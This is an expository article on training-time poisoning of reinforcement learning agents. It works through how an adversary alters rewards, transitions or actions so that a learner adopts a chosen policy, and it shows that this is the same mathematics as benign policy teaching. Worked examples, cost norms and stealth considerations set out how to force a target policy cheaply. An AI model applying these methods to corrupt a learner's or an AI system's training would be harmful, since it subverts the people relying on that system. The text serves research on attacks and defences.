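# Training-time attacks on reinforcement learning agents and their equivalence to policy teaching

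## How reinforcement learning agents train and what an adversary can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers have applied the method to driving, healthcare, product recommendation and tuning AI systems on human feedback.

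A reinforcement learning agent learns only from the rewards it receives and how its environment responds to its actions, so anyone who can alter either during training can influence the behaviour it learns. In a training-time attack, an adversary chooses a target policy, which is the behaviour they want the agent to learn, and changes the rewards or the way the environment responds so that the agent learns it. This is called environment poisoning. When a teacher uses the same methods for a benign purpose, it is called policy teaching.

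### The environment and its scores

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. Transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) give the chance that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends on the present state and action alone, however the agent got there. Last comes the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. A policy π is a rule that assigns one action to each state. (Some policies choose at random among actions, but most of the theory deals with the deterministic kind.)

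Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example MDP. Five states stand in a row, and the agent can move left or right. If it moves into the wall at the left end, it stays where it is. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, and the goal at the right end gives a reward of 1. The best policy is to keep going right. The attacker wants the agent to go left into the wall whenever it is at the left end.

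To say how much worse that is, one needs two functions. The state value V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy from then on. The state-action value Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that starts in s, takes action a once, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation connects them:

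Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

Suppose the chain has a discount of 0.9, and the step into the goal gives a reward of 1 while every other step gives −0.1. Under the policy of always going right, the state next to the goal has a value of 1. The state before it has a value of −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, the next one 0.62, and the left end 0.458. At the left end, bumping into the wall once and then going right has a value of −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.458, or about 0.312. Going right has the higher Q in every state, so the policy is optimal.

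V and Q rate states and actions. Comparing whole policies takes a single number, and Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, build one from the share of time μ(s) that a policy spends in each state. Without discounting (γ = 1), μ(s) is the long-run fraction of steps that the agent spends in s. With discounting, early visits weigh more than late ones. The score of a policy is its reward in each state, weighted by that share:

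ρ = Σ μ(s) · R(s, π(s)), with the sum over all states s.

When γ is below 1, the score is the expected discounted total reward multiplied by (1 − γ). When γ = 1, the score is the average reward per step, which suits jobs that never finish, such as keeping a warehouse stocked. An undiscounted total over an endless run usually grows without limit, so in the average-reward case V and Q add up each reward minus ρ.

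The attacker's margin is the difference between the target policy's score and another policy's score. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state some of the time, because if a policy never reached a state s, changing only its action in s would leave its score the same, and no change to the rewards could create a margin between the two versions.

### Planners and online learners

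An offline planner receives a complete description of the MDP and computes an optimal policy from it. Value iteration, a textbook method, starts with a guess at the value V(s) of every state, then repeatedly updates each value to the maximum over actions a of R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) until the values converge. The planner gathers no experience, so an adversary must finish tampering with the description before the computation starts.

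An online learner knows neither R nor P. It has to act, look at the result and improve as it goes, which gives an adversary an opening at every step. The standard example is Q-learning, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues attack. The agent keeps a table with one estimate of Q for each pair of state and action. With a small probability, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random; otherwise it picks the action with the highest entry. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′, and the agent revises the entry for what it just did:

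Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new experience changes the old estimate. The update does not depend on where r came from, so if an adversary adds δ to the reward before it reaches the agent, the agent updates its table using r + δ.

Suppose the agent in the chain has already learned the correct values, α is 0.5, and the agent steps right from the left end. An adversary lowers that single reward by 0.5. The entry for "right" drops from 0.458 to 0.208, which is below the 0.312 for "left", so the agent now walks into the wall. Each bump lowers the entry for "left", first to 0.247 and then to 0.184, which is below the entry for "right". At the third choice (random exploration aside), the agent goes right again, receives an unaltered reward and begins to recover,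 so an adversary who wants the behaviour to last has to interfere more than once.

A table works only when there are few enough states to list. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual replacement, a neural network that takes the state as input. When the network learns values, training reduces the squared gap between its output for Q and a target value computed from experience. A false reward therefore affects training through the target, as it does with a table.

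Theorists grade online learners by regret, the reward that a learner gives up while it is still learning. If ρ⋆ is the score of the best policy, then

Regret(T) = T · ρ⋆ − (the sum of the rewards received in T steps).

A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per step shrinks to zero even though the total can keep rising forever. The best algorithms for small environments have regret that grows with the square root of T, so a hundred times as many steps brings only ten times the regret. Q-learning with a fixed exploration rate is not a no-regret learner, because its random actions keep reducing its reward for as long as it runs. For discounted problems, Rakhsha and colleagues instead count the steps at which the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take.

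These guarantees apply to whatever environment the learner experiences, including a poisoned one. A learner that quickly finds the best policy for true rewards will also quickly find the best policy for false ones. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* that the learner's efficiency will "backfire" under attack.

### Attacks during training and attacks afterwards

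Much of the earlier work on attacking these agents altered the observations of an agent that had already been trained. In a video game, changing a few pixels of a frame can make a trained network choose the wrong move. The attack doesn't change the policy, which is the rule that maps states to actions. Researchers call this a test-time attack. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it evasion and gives the example of markings on a stop sign that make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. NIST uses the term "poisoning" for corrupting data during training.

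Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) point out that a test-time attack stops working as soon as the attacker stops, whereas poisoning has a long-term effect because it changes the policy. That effect lasts if training ends before the poisoned policy is corrected, but if the agent keeps learning, uncorrupted rewards can undo it, as they do in the chain. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) lists a separate type, backdoor attacks, which plant a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present.

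### What the adversary can change

Research on these attacks most often targets rewards. The review of earlier work in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists seven papers on poisoning rewards, two on transitions and one on actions. Rewards are also the easiest part for an outsider to change. A recommender system shows a customer an item (the action) and treats clicks, purchases or time spent on a page as the reward, so anyone who poses as a customer can influence it. Rakhsha and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a dishonest seller on a shopping platform who posts fake purchases, reviews or comments so that the ranking system learns to promote the seller's product. The seller would not need to break into the system. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) add the case of a developer who trains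 an agent on somebody else's simulator. Whoever controls the simulator can also alter the rewards.

Tampering with transitions means changing which state follows an action. Rakhsha and colleagues argue that this is sometimes the more natural attack. In stock control, market supply and demand determine the next state, and a large enough trader can shift both. In a conversation, the state is what the speakers have said so far, so a hostile user changes it with every reply.

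Some agents learn from a stored record of past actions and rewards, often generated by another system. An adversary can attack these agents by editing the record. Zhang and colleagues consider this easier than interfering with a live learner, because the attacker can see all the data at once and does not have to make changes in real time.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) defines action poisoning as replacing the agent's chosen action with another before it takes effect. The agent then attributes the consequences of the substituted action to the one it chose. For the learner, this amounts to a change in both rewards and transitions.

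The remaining channel is the agent's observations, and test-time attacks mostly use this one. Unlike altered transitions, which move the agent to a different state, altered observations leave the true state unchanged but give the agent false information about it.

### What the adversary knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the agent and its environment. In the version that Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm and can read the agent's table of Q values at every step, but can't foresee random events. A black-box attacker starts without any of this knowledge. The one in the 2021 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues observes states, actions and rewards, and assumes only that the learners are competent. The dishonest seller is much closer to a black-box attacker, since sellers rarely know how a platform's ranking algorithm works or how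 the market will respond.

In a NIST presentation, Vassilev uses "gray-box" for attacks that fall between white-box and black-box. The attack in the 2020 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues is gray-box because the attacker knows the true rewards and transitions but not the agent's algorithm. Papers do not always define these terms the same way, so a claim that a "white-box" attack succeeds means little unless the reader checks what the attacker could see.

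### The case of Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline sixteen hours later, after it had posted many racist and misogynistic messages. Zhang and colleagues cite Tay as a real-world example of the threat they study, because Twitter users deliberately taught it to be offensive. Tay would be a rare public case of reward poisoning if it learned by reinforcement, but the evidence that it did is poor.

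*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), the cited source, studies how Twitter users talked about Tay. Neff and Nagy state that they do not aim to show Tay's inner workings or explain why the bot turned antisocial, but the details they report suggest that rewards were not the cause. Tay was an offshoot of XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China, and both could store past conversations, search them and use them to rank possible replies. Neff and Nagy also relay a journalist's account of message-board users who shared a way to make Tay repeat offensive statements, which a bot can do without learning anything.

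*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes chat as a Markov decision process in which user responses supply the reward and the aim is a long conversation, but the system itself was more conventional. The bot retrieved 70% of its replies from its own past conversations, and the neural network that produced new replies had learned to imitate human ones. Hand-written rules ran many of the specialised skills. Engineers did much of the trial and error themselves, testing new components on users and keeping those that lengthened conversations or attracted more people. This describes XiaoIce two years after Tay, so it does not establish how Tay worked.

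In its first statement, Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (quoted by Ingram, 2016, in *Fortune*). This description is compatible with almost any learning method. The Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists the incident under poisoned training data because Tay learned from its exchanges with Twitter users, some of whom fed it abuse. That description fits the public record better than reward manipulation does. No published account identifies a reward signal that the users manipulated, and imitation or plain repetition would explain Tay's posts just as well.

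## What it means to force a policy on a learner

To be sure that an agent will learn the target policy π†, an attacker must do more than make π† optimal in the poisoned environment. Optimal means only that no other policy has a higher score, so other policies may tie with it. For example, if the attacker set every reward in the five-state chain to zero, every policy would score zero, and both π† and the original policy of always going right would be optimal. The agent's choice would then depend on how its algorithm breaks ties, which the attacker may not know.

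*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) requires the target policy to be the only optimal one, which creates a technical problem. Suppose a single state has two actions, the target action with a reward of 0 and another with a reward of 1, and the attacker can change only the target action's reward. Raising it to 1 produces a tie. Raising it to 1.1 works, but so does 1.01, and because there is no smallest number above 1, there is no smallest successful change. Requiring the target action's reward to exceed the other by at least a fixed margin ε > 0 solves this, because the smallest successful change then raises it to exactly 1 + ε.

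Rakhsha and colleagues apply the margin to the policy's score. The target is ε-robust optimal in a poisoned environment M if

ρ(π†, M) ≥ ρ(π, M) + ε, for every deterministic policy π other than π†.

The margin requirement has to be limited to other deterministic policies. A policy that follows the target but picks another action once in a thousand visits to a state scores almost the same as the target, and rarer deviations shrink the gap toward zero, so no positive margin could hold against every stochastic policy.

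The margin also covers agents that plan imperfectly. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) models an agent that may choose any deterministic policy whose score is less than ε below the best. If the target leads every other policy by at least ε, it is the only one the agent can choose. A small margin can require a large lead in total discounted reward. At γ = 0.99, for example, a margin of 0.1 is a lead of 10.

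### Why checking the neighbours is enough

The definition contains one inequality for every rival policy. With |A| actions available in each of |S| states, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so there are |A|^|S| − 1 rivals. With two actions, ten states give 1,023 inequalities and a hundred states give about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that if the target policy beats each of its neighbours by ε, it beats every other policy by ε. A neighbour, written π†{s; a}, takes action a in state s and follows the target everywhere else. There are |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, far fewer than the total number of policies. With two actions, there are 10 neighbours for ten states and 100 for a hundred states.

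The proof starts by comparing the target with one neighbour:

ρ(π†) − ρ(π†{s; a}) = μ(s) · [Q(s, π†(s)) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q gives the values under the target policy, and μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s. The two policies differ only in s, so the gap in their scores is the loss from one deviation multiplied by how often the deviation happens. Every policy visits every state, so μ(s) is positive, and if the target policy scores higher than the neighbour, its action in s has the higher Q. If the target scores higher than all its neighbours, its action has the highest Q in every state, so the target is the only optimal policy.

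More distant rivals also trail the target by at least ε. To see why, take a rival that differs from the target in k states. Because the rival is worse than the target, switching to the target action would raise its score in at least one of those states. After that switch, it differs in k − 1 states. Repeating the step leads to a neighbour, a policy that differs from the target in just one state. This neighbour trails the target by at least ε, and the original rival scored lower than the neighbour, so it trails by even more.

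A toy environment from Ma and colleagues illustrates this. It has two states, A and B. Staying put gives a reward of 1, moving to the other state gives 0, the discount is 0.9, and the target policy is always to move. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the attacker changes the reward for moving to x and the reward for staying to y. The target then scores x. A neighbouring policy, which differs from the target only by staying in A, spends 95% of its discounted time there and scores 0.95y + 0.05x. The policy that stays in both states scores y. To beat the neighbour by a margin of 0.1, the target needs x to exceed y by about 0.105. To beat the more distant policy by the same margin, it needs a difference of only 0.1.

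The same shortcut appears in research unrelated to attacks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a reward function can express. Their reward-design algorithm compares acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action.

### The cheapest successful change

Let R̄ and P̄ be the rewards and transitions of the original environment M̄, and R and P those of a poisoned environment M. The attacker's general problem is to choose R and P so as to

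minimise Cost(M, M̄)

subject to ρ(π†, M) ≥ ρ(π†{s; a}, M) + ε, for every state s and every action a other than π†(s),

and P(s, a, s′) ≥ δ · P̄(s, a, s′), for all s, a and s′.

The attacker changes the environment as little as possible while making the target policy outperform each neighbour by the margin. The last condition, with δ between 0 and 1, prevents the attacker from reducing the probability of any possible transition to zero. Every state therefore stays reachable, as the neighbour lemma requires.

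The short list of inequalities makes a proposed attack easy to check, but finding one can still be hard. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who cannot edit rewards or transitions but controls a second agent in the same environment. A neighbour test still works if every policy visits every state. But deciding whether any successful attack exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. In the paper's simplest example, the victim earns 1 for matching the second agent's choice between a and b, or r for doing nothing, and the attacker wants it to do nothing. The second agent does best by choosing a and b equally often, but the victim can still earn 0.5 on average by guessing, so the attack works only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. An attacker who could edit rewards could succeed by raising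 r to 1 + ε.

### Measuring the cost

Rakhsha and colleagues first assign a cost to each pair of state and action:

c(s, a) = C_r · |R(s, a) − R̄(s, a)| + C_p · Σ |P(s, a, s′) − P̄(s, a, s′)|, with the sum over all next states s′.

The weights C_r and C_p set how much a change in reward counts relative to a change in probability, since the two have no common unit. The simulations use weights of 3 for rewards and 1 for transitions. Changing a reward by 0.1 then counts for 0.3, as much as shifting 0.15 of probability from one next state to another, because the sum includes both the loss and the gain. Letting one weight grow without limit rules out the corresponding kind of change.

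A norm combines these costs into one number, (Σ cᵖ)^(1/p). With p = 1 it is their sum, and as p grows towards infinity it approaches the largest single cost. For a planner, which receives its environment once, researchers usually measure the largest change. In the toy environment, moving starts worth 1 less than staying and must end up worth 0.105 more. Raising both rewards for moving by about 0.553 and lowering both rewards for staying by the same amount keeps the largest change as small as possible.

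Against an online learner, the attacker changes rewards step by step, so the total change over time matters more than the largest single change. The even split does badly on that measure because the attacker must keep adding 0.553 at every step, even after the agent has learned to move. Lowering only the rewards for staying, by 1.105, doubles the largest change but requires no interference when the agent moves.

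The choice of norm also affects how costs grow with the number of stored records, T. Ma and colleagues' upper bound on the cost of editing these records grows in proportion to T when the cost is the sum of the changes, grows with the square root of T when p = 2, and does not grow when the cost is the largest change. Costs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same norm.

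Rakhsha and colleagues want to keep the changes small so that the attack is stealthy. Small changes are plausibly harder to notice, but the formula for their size doesn't include a model of a defender, so stealth is an assumption. The choice of norm also affects how the changes might be detected. Minimising the largest change can spread small edits over every reward, which could show up in long-run averages. Minimising the total change can leave a few large edits, which a simple check for implausible rewards might catch.

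Zhang and colleagues instead cap the size of each reward change and minimise the time the agent spends off the target policy.

### Agents that never settle on a policy

An online learner may keep changing its policy as long as it runs, so there may be no final policy to compare with the target. Rakhsha and colleagues instead measure the average mismatch, the share of steps at which the agent's action differs from the target action. In the shorter conference version of their work, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), the attack succeeds if this share shrinks to zero as training goes on.

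Zhang and colleagues count the steps at which the agent's Q table ranks an unwanted action first in any state the attacker cares about. This count can disagree with the average mismatch between the agent's actions and the target policy. An agent with two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1 takes the wrong action about 5% of the time even if its table matches the target perfectly, so its average mismatch never reaches zero. A table that is wrong only in a state the agent never enters adds to Zhang and colleagues' count but not to the average mismatch.

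### States the target rarely or never visits

Unless every policy visits every state, ε-robust optimality can be impossible to achieve, because no choice of rewards can separate two policies that differ only in an unreachable state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats such policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes.

Banihashem and colleagues, and later Mohammadi and colleagues, build this into the attacker's goal by requiring the agent to follow the target policy in every state that policy visits and letting it do anything elsewhere. The neighbour lemma then needs adjusting, because one deviation can take the agent into states where its behaviour is unspecified. Banihashem and colleagues consider every way the agent could behave there and set the required gap in Q for the worst case. The resulting attack always meets the goal but can make somewhat larger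 changes than necessary. Under this weaker goal, the agent may not behave as the attacker wants if it later starts in a new state or something pushes it off its usual path.

Ma and colleagues avoid the difficulty by applying the margin to Q in every state:

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every state s and every action a other than π†(s).

Q describes what would happen if the agent started in s, so this condition covers states that the agent never reaches from its usual start. The condition suits a planner that computes an action for every state. Ma and colleagues prove that changing rewards alone can satisfy it for any target policy if the training data include every state-action pair.

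The two definitions also differ in the Q gap they require at rarely visited states. By the identity in the neighbour proof, a score margin of ε requires a Q gap of ε/μ(s). If the neighbour spends 1% of its time in s, a margin of 0.1 requires a Q gap of 10 under the score definition but only 0.1 under the Q definition. The same margin can therefore be a hundred times as demanding in one paper as in another.

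### Targets that leave some choices free

A full target policy specifies an action for every state, so it is laborious to write by hand. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues instead train an agent on altered rewards and use the policy it learns as the target. For a simulated running robot, for example, they reward running backwards. They then discard the altered environment and try to force the target policy by poisoning the original environment.

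An attacker can instead specify a partial target policy, which Zhang and colleagues define as a set of acceptable actions for each state. If the set for a state contains every action, the attacker does not care what the agent does there. They argue that in many applications the attacker cares about only a few states.

Letting the attacker accept any of several actions in a state can only lower the minimum attack cost, but it can make the best attack much harder to find. Suppose a state has three actions and the attacker accepts either of the first two. Q values of (1, −1, 0.5) meet the goal, and so do (−1, 1, 0.5), but their average, (0, 0, 0.5), does not. The set of successful Q tables is therefore not convex, which rules out the standard methods that rely on convexity. The set is convex if, in each state, the attacker accepts either a single action or all of them.

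Banihashem and colleagues prove that when each state has a set of permitted actions, finding the smallest reward change that forces a permitted policy is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing one within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of |S| · |A|. There can be exponentially many permitted policies, and each may require a different change. An attacker can always pick one and force it, but the change may be larger than necessary. In one of their test environments, three exits gave rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and the action leading to the first was forbidden. Their objective was the size of the reward change minus the agent's score under the original rewards, so lower was better. Forcing the best permitted policy gave 14.96. A local search gave 3.82 by steering the agent to the exit worth 5, which took a smaller reward change than steering it to the exit worth 10.

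Some partial targets depend on combinations of choices across states. Abel and colleagues consider two states with two actions each, where the acceptable policies use each action exactly once. No reward function makes those two policies optimal without also making the other two optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that each state has a set of best actions, and every policy that uses only those actions is optimal. This limits a designer who wants exactly the acceptable policies to be optimal, but an attacker who is satisfied with any one of them can choose one and force it.

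### Random target policies

By the same rule, no attacker can force a random policy through rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the target is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If that policy is optimal, all three actions must be equally good, so always playing rock is optimal too. The attacker can make the target as good as the deterministic policies, but not better by any margin.

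Mohammadi and colleagues allow random targets by replacing the required margin with a penalty on the attacker for any gap between the target's score and the best score the victim could achieve. An attack can close this gap and still leave the victim free to play rock every time.

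## Why teaching a policy and attacking a learner are the same problem

Computer scientists first treated the problem of getting an agent to adopt a chosen policy within a limited budget as a question about incentives. Zhang and Parkes (2008) called this problem policy teaching in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*. Their examples are a teacher who gives gold stars for correct homework, parents who allow more television if their child comes home after school, and a firm that offers discounts. Each can add to the other party's rewards but cannot choose that party's actions.

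### Paying for a policy

*Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers an "interested party" who has already chosen a target policy for an agent. The party adds an incentive Δ(s) to the reward in each state, and the agent plans as if its reward were R(s) + Δ(s). Incentives cannot be negative, and their expected discounted total under the target policy cannot exceed a budget. The agent must also prefer the target to any other policy by a positive margin. These conditions are all linear in Δ, so linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, finds the incentives with the lowest expected payout or shows that no incentives meet the conditions.

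Suppose the interested party wants the agent in the five-state chain to keep bumping into the wall at the left end. Each bump gives a reward of −0.1, so at a discount of 0.9 bumping forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. Going right is worth 0.458, so the incentive has to make up a difference of 1.458. Adding 0.15 to the reward for each bump adds 1.5 in total, which is just enough because it raises the value of bumping forever to 0.5. With a budget of 1, no incentive would work.

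This example rewards an action, whereas Zhang and Parkes attach incentives to states. State-based rewards cannot force every policy. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states or move between them, no state-based rewards can make it strictly prefer to stay in whichever state it is in, because each state would have to be worth more than the other. Zhang and Parkes note that rewards for state-action pairs remove this limit and that their results still apply.

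### Inferring preferences from responses

The interested party usually doesn't know the agent's own rewards, and watching the agent doesn't fully reveal them. Suppose the party knows everything about the chain except the reward g for reaching the goal. The agent always goes right, which is consistent with any g above −1. The party needs to know g more precisely than that, because the agent will switch to bumping only if the incentive per bump exceeds 0.0729 · (1 + g). In Zhang and Parkes's example of a car buyer, an offer of five dollars off will fail even if the seller has correctly worked out which cars the buyer prefers.

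Their solution is to make offers and learn from refusals. The party guesses that g is 0.5, works out that a payment of 0.11 should be enough, and offers it. The agent keeps going right, so g must be at least 0.51. The party then guesses 1.2 and offers 0.165. The agent, whose true g is 1, starts bumping, and the process stops. The party never learns the exact value of g, only that it lies between about 0.51 and 1.26.

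With an unknown reward in every state, the method works the same way in more dimensions. Each policy that the agent adopts gives a set of linear inequalities that its rewards must satisfy, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Together they confine the rewards to a convex region, and each failed offer cuts off part of it. If the party always guesses the region's centre of mass, a failed offer removes at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. The number of rounds is then at most

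|S| · log_b(R_max/δ), with b = 1/(1 − 1/e) and δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ),

where R_max is the largest reward the agent could have. For 100 states, an R_max of 1, a margin of 0.01 and a discount of 0.7, that is about 1,340 rounds, too many to try on a real person. The practical version does much better. It chooses a guess well inside the region and incentives that would force the target by a wide margin, so that a failure rules out a lot at once. In a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser paid a publisher to rearrange a website's links, this took about 10 rounds on average with up to 100 states. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, extended the approach to parties who see only part of the agent's behaviour or have only a partial target policy.

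### From incentives to attacks

Zhang and Parkes saw payments as one kind of "environment design", which could also include building a door in a wall or changing the links on a website. They expected that finding an environment to induce a given policy might be much harder when the changes went beyond rewards. Twelve years later, Rakhsha and colleagues studied the same changes as attacks and found that altering transitions was much harder than altering rewards, and sometimes could not force the target policy at all.

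The link between the two lines of work came from machine teaching, the study of designing training data so that a known kind of learner ends up with a chosen model. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) sorts the field by who teaches whom, with computer tutoring systems as an example of machines teaching humans. It calls data poisoning a special case in which a machine teaches a machine, because the attacker picks the model that the victim should learn and changes the training data accordingly, preferably without being noticed.

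Both papers by Rakhsha and colleagues carry this over to reinforcement learning in a footnote, which calls poisoning "mathematically equivalent" to machine teaching with the adversary as the teacher. They also list the 2008 and 2009 work on incentives among earlier studies of reward poisoning. They don't prove the equivalence, but the argument is short:

1. The learner's policy depends only on the rewards and transitions it receives.
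2. The teacher and the attacker can make the same changes, and both want the smallest change that makes the target policy optimal by the margin ε.
3. Any change that works for one therefore works for the other at the same cost, so they share the same best solution and the same bounds on what it costs.

Given the premises, teaching a policy and attacking a learner are the same optimisation problem, because the problem has no variable for the purpose of the change. The more important question is how often the premises are true.

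### Real income and false readings

An agent actually receives an incentive, whereas a poisoned reward only appears to be higher. If an attacker makes each bump in the chain appear to give 0.15 more than it does, the agent learns the same Q values as one that really receives an extra 0.15 per bump. The agent that receives the incentive collects a total worth 0.5, up from 0.458 before, while the poisoned agent collects −1 and whoever relies on it bears the loss.

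The 2008 scheme never leaves the agent worse off. Its incentives are never negative, so an agent that kept its old policy would do at least as well as before, and it switches only if switching is better still. A poisoned agent's true score, however, falls by the full gap between the original best policy and the target policy.

The ban on negative incentives also changes which solutions are possible. If the interested party could fine the agent 1.46 for going right at the left end, going right would be worth −1.002, slightly less than bumping forever. The agent would keep bumping and never incur the fine, and the party would pay nothing. An attacker can do the equivalent by lowering one reward by 1.46. Zhang and Parkes don't allow negative incentives, so their teacher can run out of money, while Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attacker who may raise or lower any reward without limit can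 always force the target policy.

The two lines of work also measure solutions differently. Zhang and Parkes count the money the party expects to pay under the target policy, while Rakhsha and colleagues count the size of the changes, including changes to rewards that the agent will never collect. A solution can therefore score low on one measure and high on the other.

So the second premise fails if one compares the 2008 teacher with the 2020 attacker. But these differences do not separate teachers from attackers in general. A developer who trains a robot on rewards the developer designed pays the robot nothing, while a company that bribes a rival's employee pays real money. A teacher and an attacker have the same problem if they are allowed the same changes and measure cost the same way.

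### Learners that consider the motive

For standard algorithms such as Q-learning, the first premise holds by construction because the update does not depend on where a reward came from. A teacher could announce the target policy in advance, and the algorithm would learn exactly as it would from a secret attacker who gave the same rewards.

People may refuse an offer to get a better one. A child who realises that this works may hold out for more television. In the chain, an agent with a true g of 1 would accept 0.15 per bump, but by refusing it could make the party believe that g is higher and offer more. Zhang and Parkes rule this out by assuming that their agent plans with the current incentives and ignores future ones. They state in a footnote that a simple teaching rule can still succeed with a strategic agent if the agent is patient enough and the target is achievable within the party's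 limit on incentives.

People may also treat rewards as messages. A pupil who gets a gold star can infer what the teacher wants and do more of it, even when there is no star to earn. The same pupil might reject a reward from someone who seems to have bad intentions. An artificial agent could be designed to give less weight to suspicious-looking rewards, but this defence would also hinder a well-meaning teacher whose rewards looked unusual.

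### Choosing the target as well as the change

A fixed target policy makes the problem easier than it often is in practice. A teacher may be happy with many study habits and not know which of them the available gold stars can encourage. Zhang and Parkes address this in their value-based version of policy teaching, where the interested party has its own reward function and the goal is to find the policy that does best under it among those the budget can induce.

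It is NP-hard for a party with a limited budget to choose which of an agent's actions to pay for. The proof expresses the knapsack problem, in which someone must choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold, as a problem of this kind. The agent passes a series of items and can take or leave each one. It dislikes carrying weight, so the party has to pay for every item it wants the agent to take. The budget acts as the bag's capacity, so choosing which actions to pay for is the same as choosing what to pack.

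The test case was a simulated child who enjoys stopping at the park on the way home. The parents' budget was usually enough to get the child to come home after the park, but rarely to come straight home. Without knowing the child's rewards in advance, the best version of the method found the best policy within the budget in fewer than seven rounds on average. Computation was a bigger obstacle, because solving the problem exactly with known rewards took about 20 seconds for 16 states and four to seven minutes for 20, and the time appeared to grow exponentially.

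Banihashem and colleagues call their version of the problem, in which a designer forbids certain actions, admissible policy teaching. The designer also cares about the agent's score under the original rewards R̄, so the aim is to minimise

‖R̄ − R‖₂ − λ · ρ(π, R̄),

where λ sets how much that score matters against the size of the reward change. They describe the problem as a "dual" to poisoning, since the designer steers the agent away from some actions instead of towards one policy.

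The local search first finds the permitted policy with the highest original score and calculates how much the rewards must change to force it. It then forbids one of that policy's actions, finds the best remaining policy, and switches to it if the objective improves. In one test, the original rewards encouraged an agent to walk on grass that the designer wanted to protect. Forcing the best permitted policy sent the agent around the grass to the same goal, with an objective of 9.46 (lower is better). The search reached 7.92 by sending the agent to a different goal, which had a lower original score but needed a smaller reward change.

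However, the original rewards are not necessarily what the designer values. In the grass example, they include a bonus of 10 for stepping on the grass, which is the agent's preference. Only the ban on doing so represents the designer's wishes. Performance under R̄ is a good measure of benefit when R̄ describes the task correctly, but a poor one when the teacher is there to correct R̄.

The problem is easy if actions don't affect which state comes next, as when a website makes one recommendation to each of a stream of unrelated visitors. The best target is then the permitted action with the highest original reward. Suppose that action has a reward of 1, two forbidden actions have rewards of 2 and 3, and the margin is 0.1. The best solution raises the permitted action's reward to about 2.07 and lowers the other two to about 1.97. The increase equals the sum of the two reductions.

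Attackers, like teachers, can leave the choice of target policy open. The dishonest seller on a shopping platform would accept any ranking policy that promotes their product, and so faces the same hard problem as the parents. Banihashem and colleagues point out that if λ is zero, the designer's problem becomes a more general form of the reward-poisoning attack.

Banihashem and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on how much the rewards must change to force a policy. Both bounds rise in proportion to how much worse that policy scores than the original best policy. The lower bound holds because if no reward changes by more than c, no policy's score changes by more than c, so the change can close a gap of at most 2c. An attacker therefore needs a large change to force a very harmful policy, as does a teacher who wants behaviour that the original rewards strongly discourage.

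### Reward changes that leave the policy alone

Many designers change rewards for the opposite reason: they like the policy that the original rewards would produce and want the agent to learn it faster. This is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, gave a way to do it without changing which policies are optimal. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and adds

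F(s, a, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole run, the potentials cancel. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts it again, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The Q value of every action in a state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the ranking of the actions stays the same.

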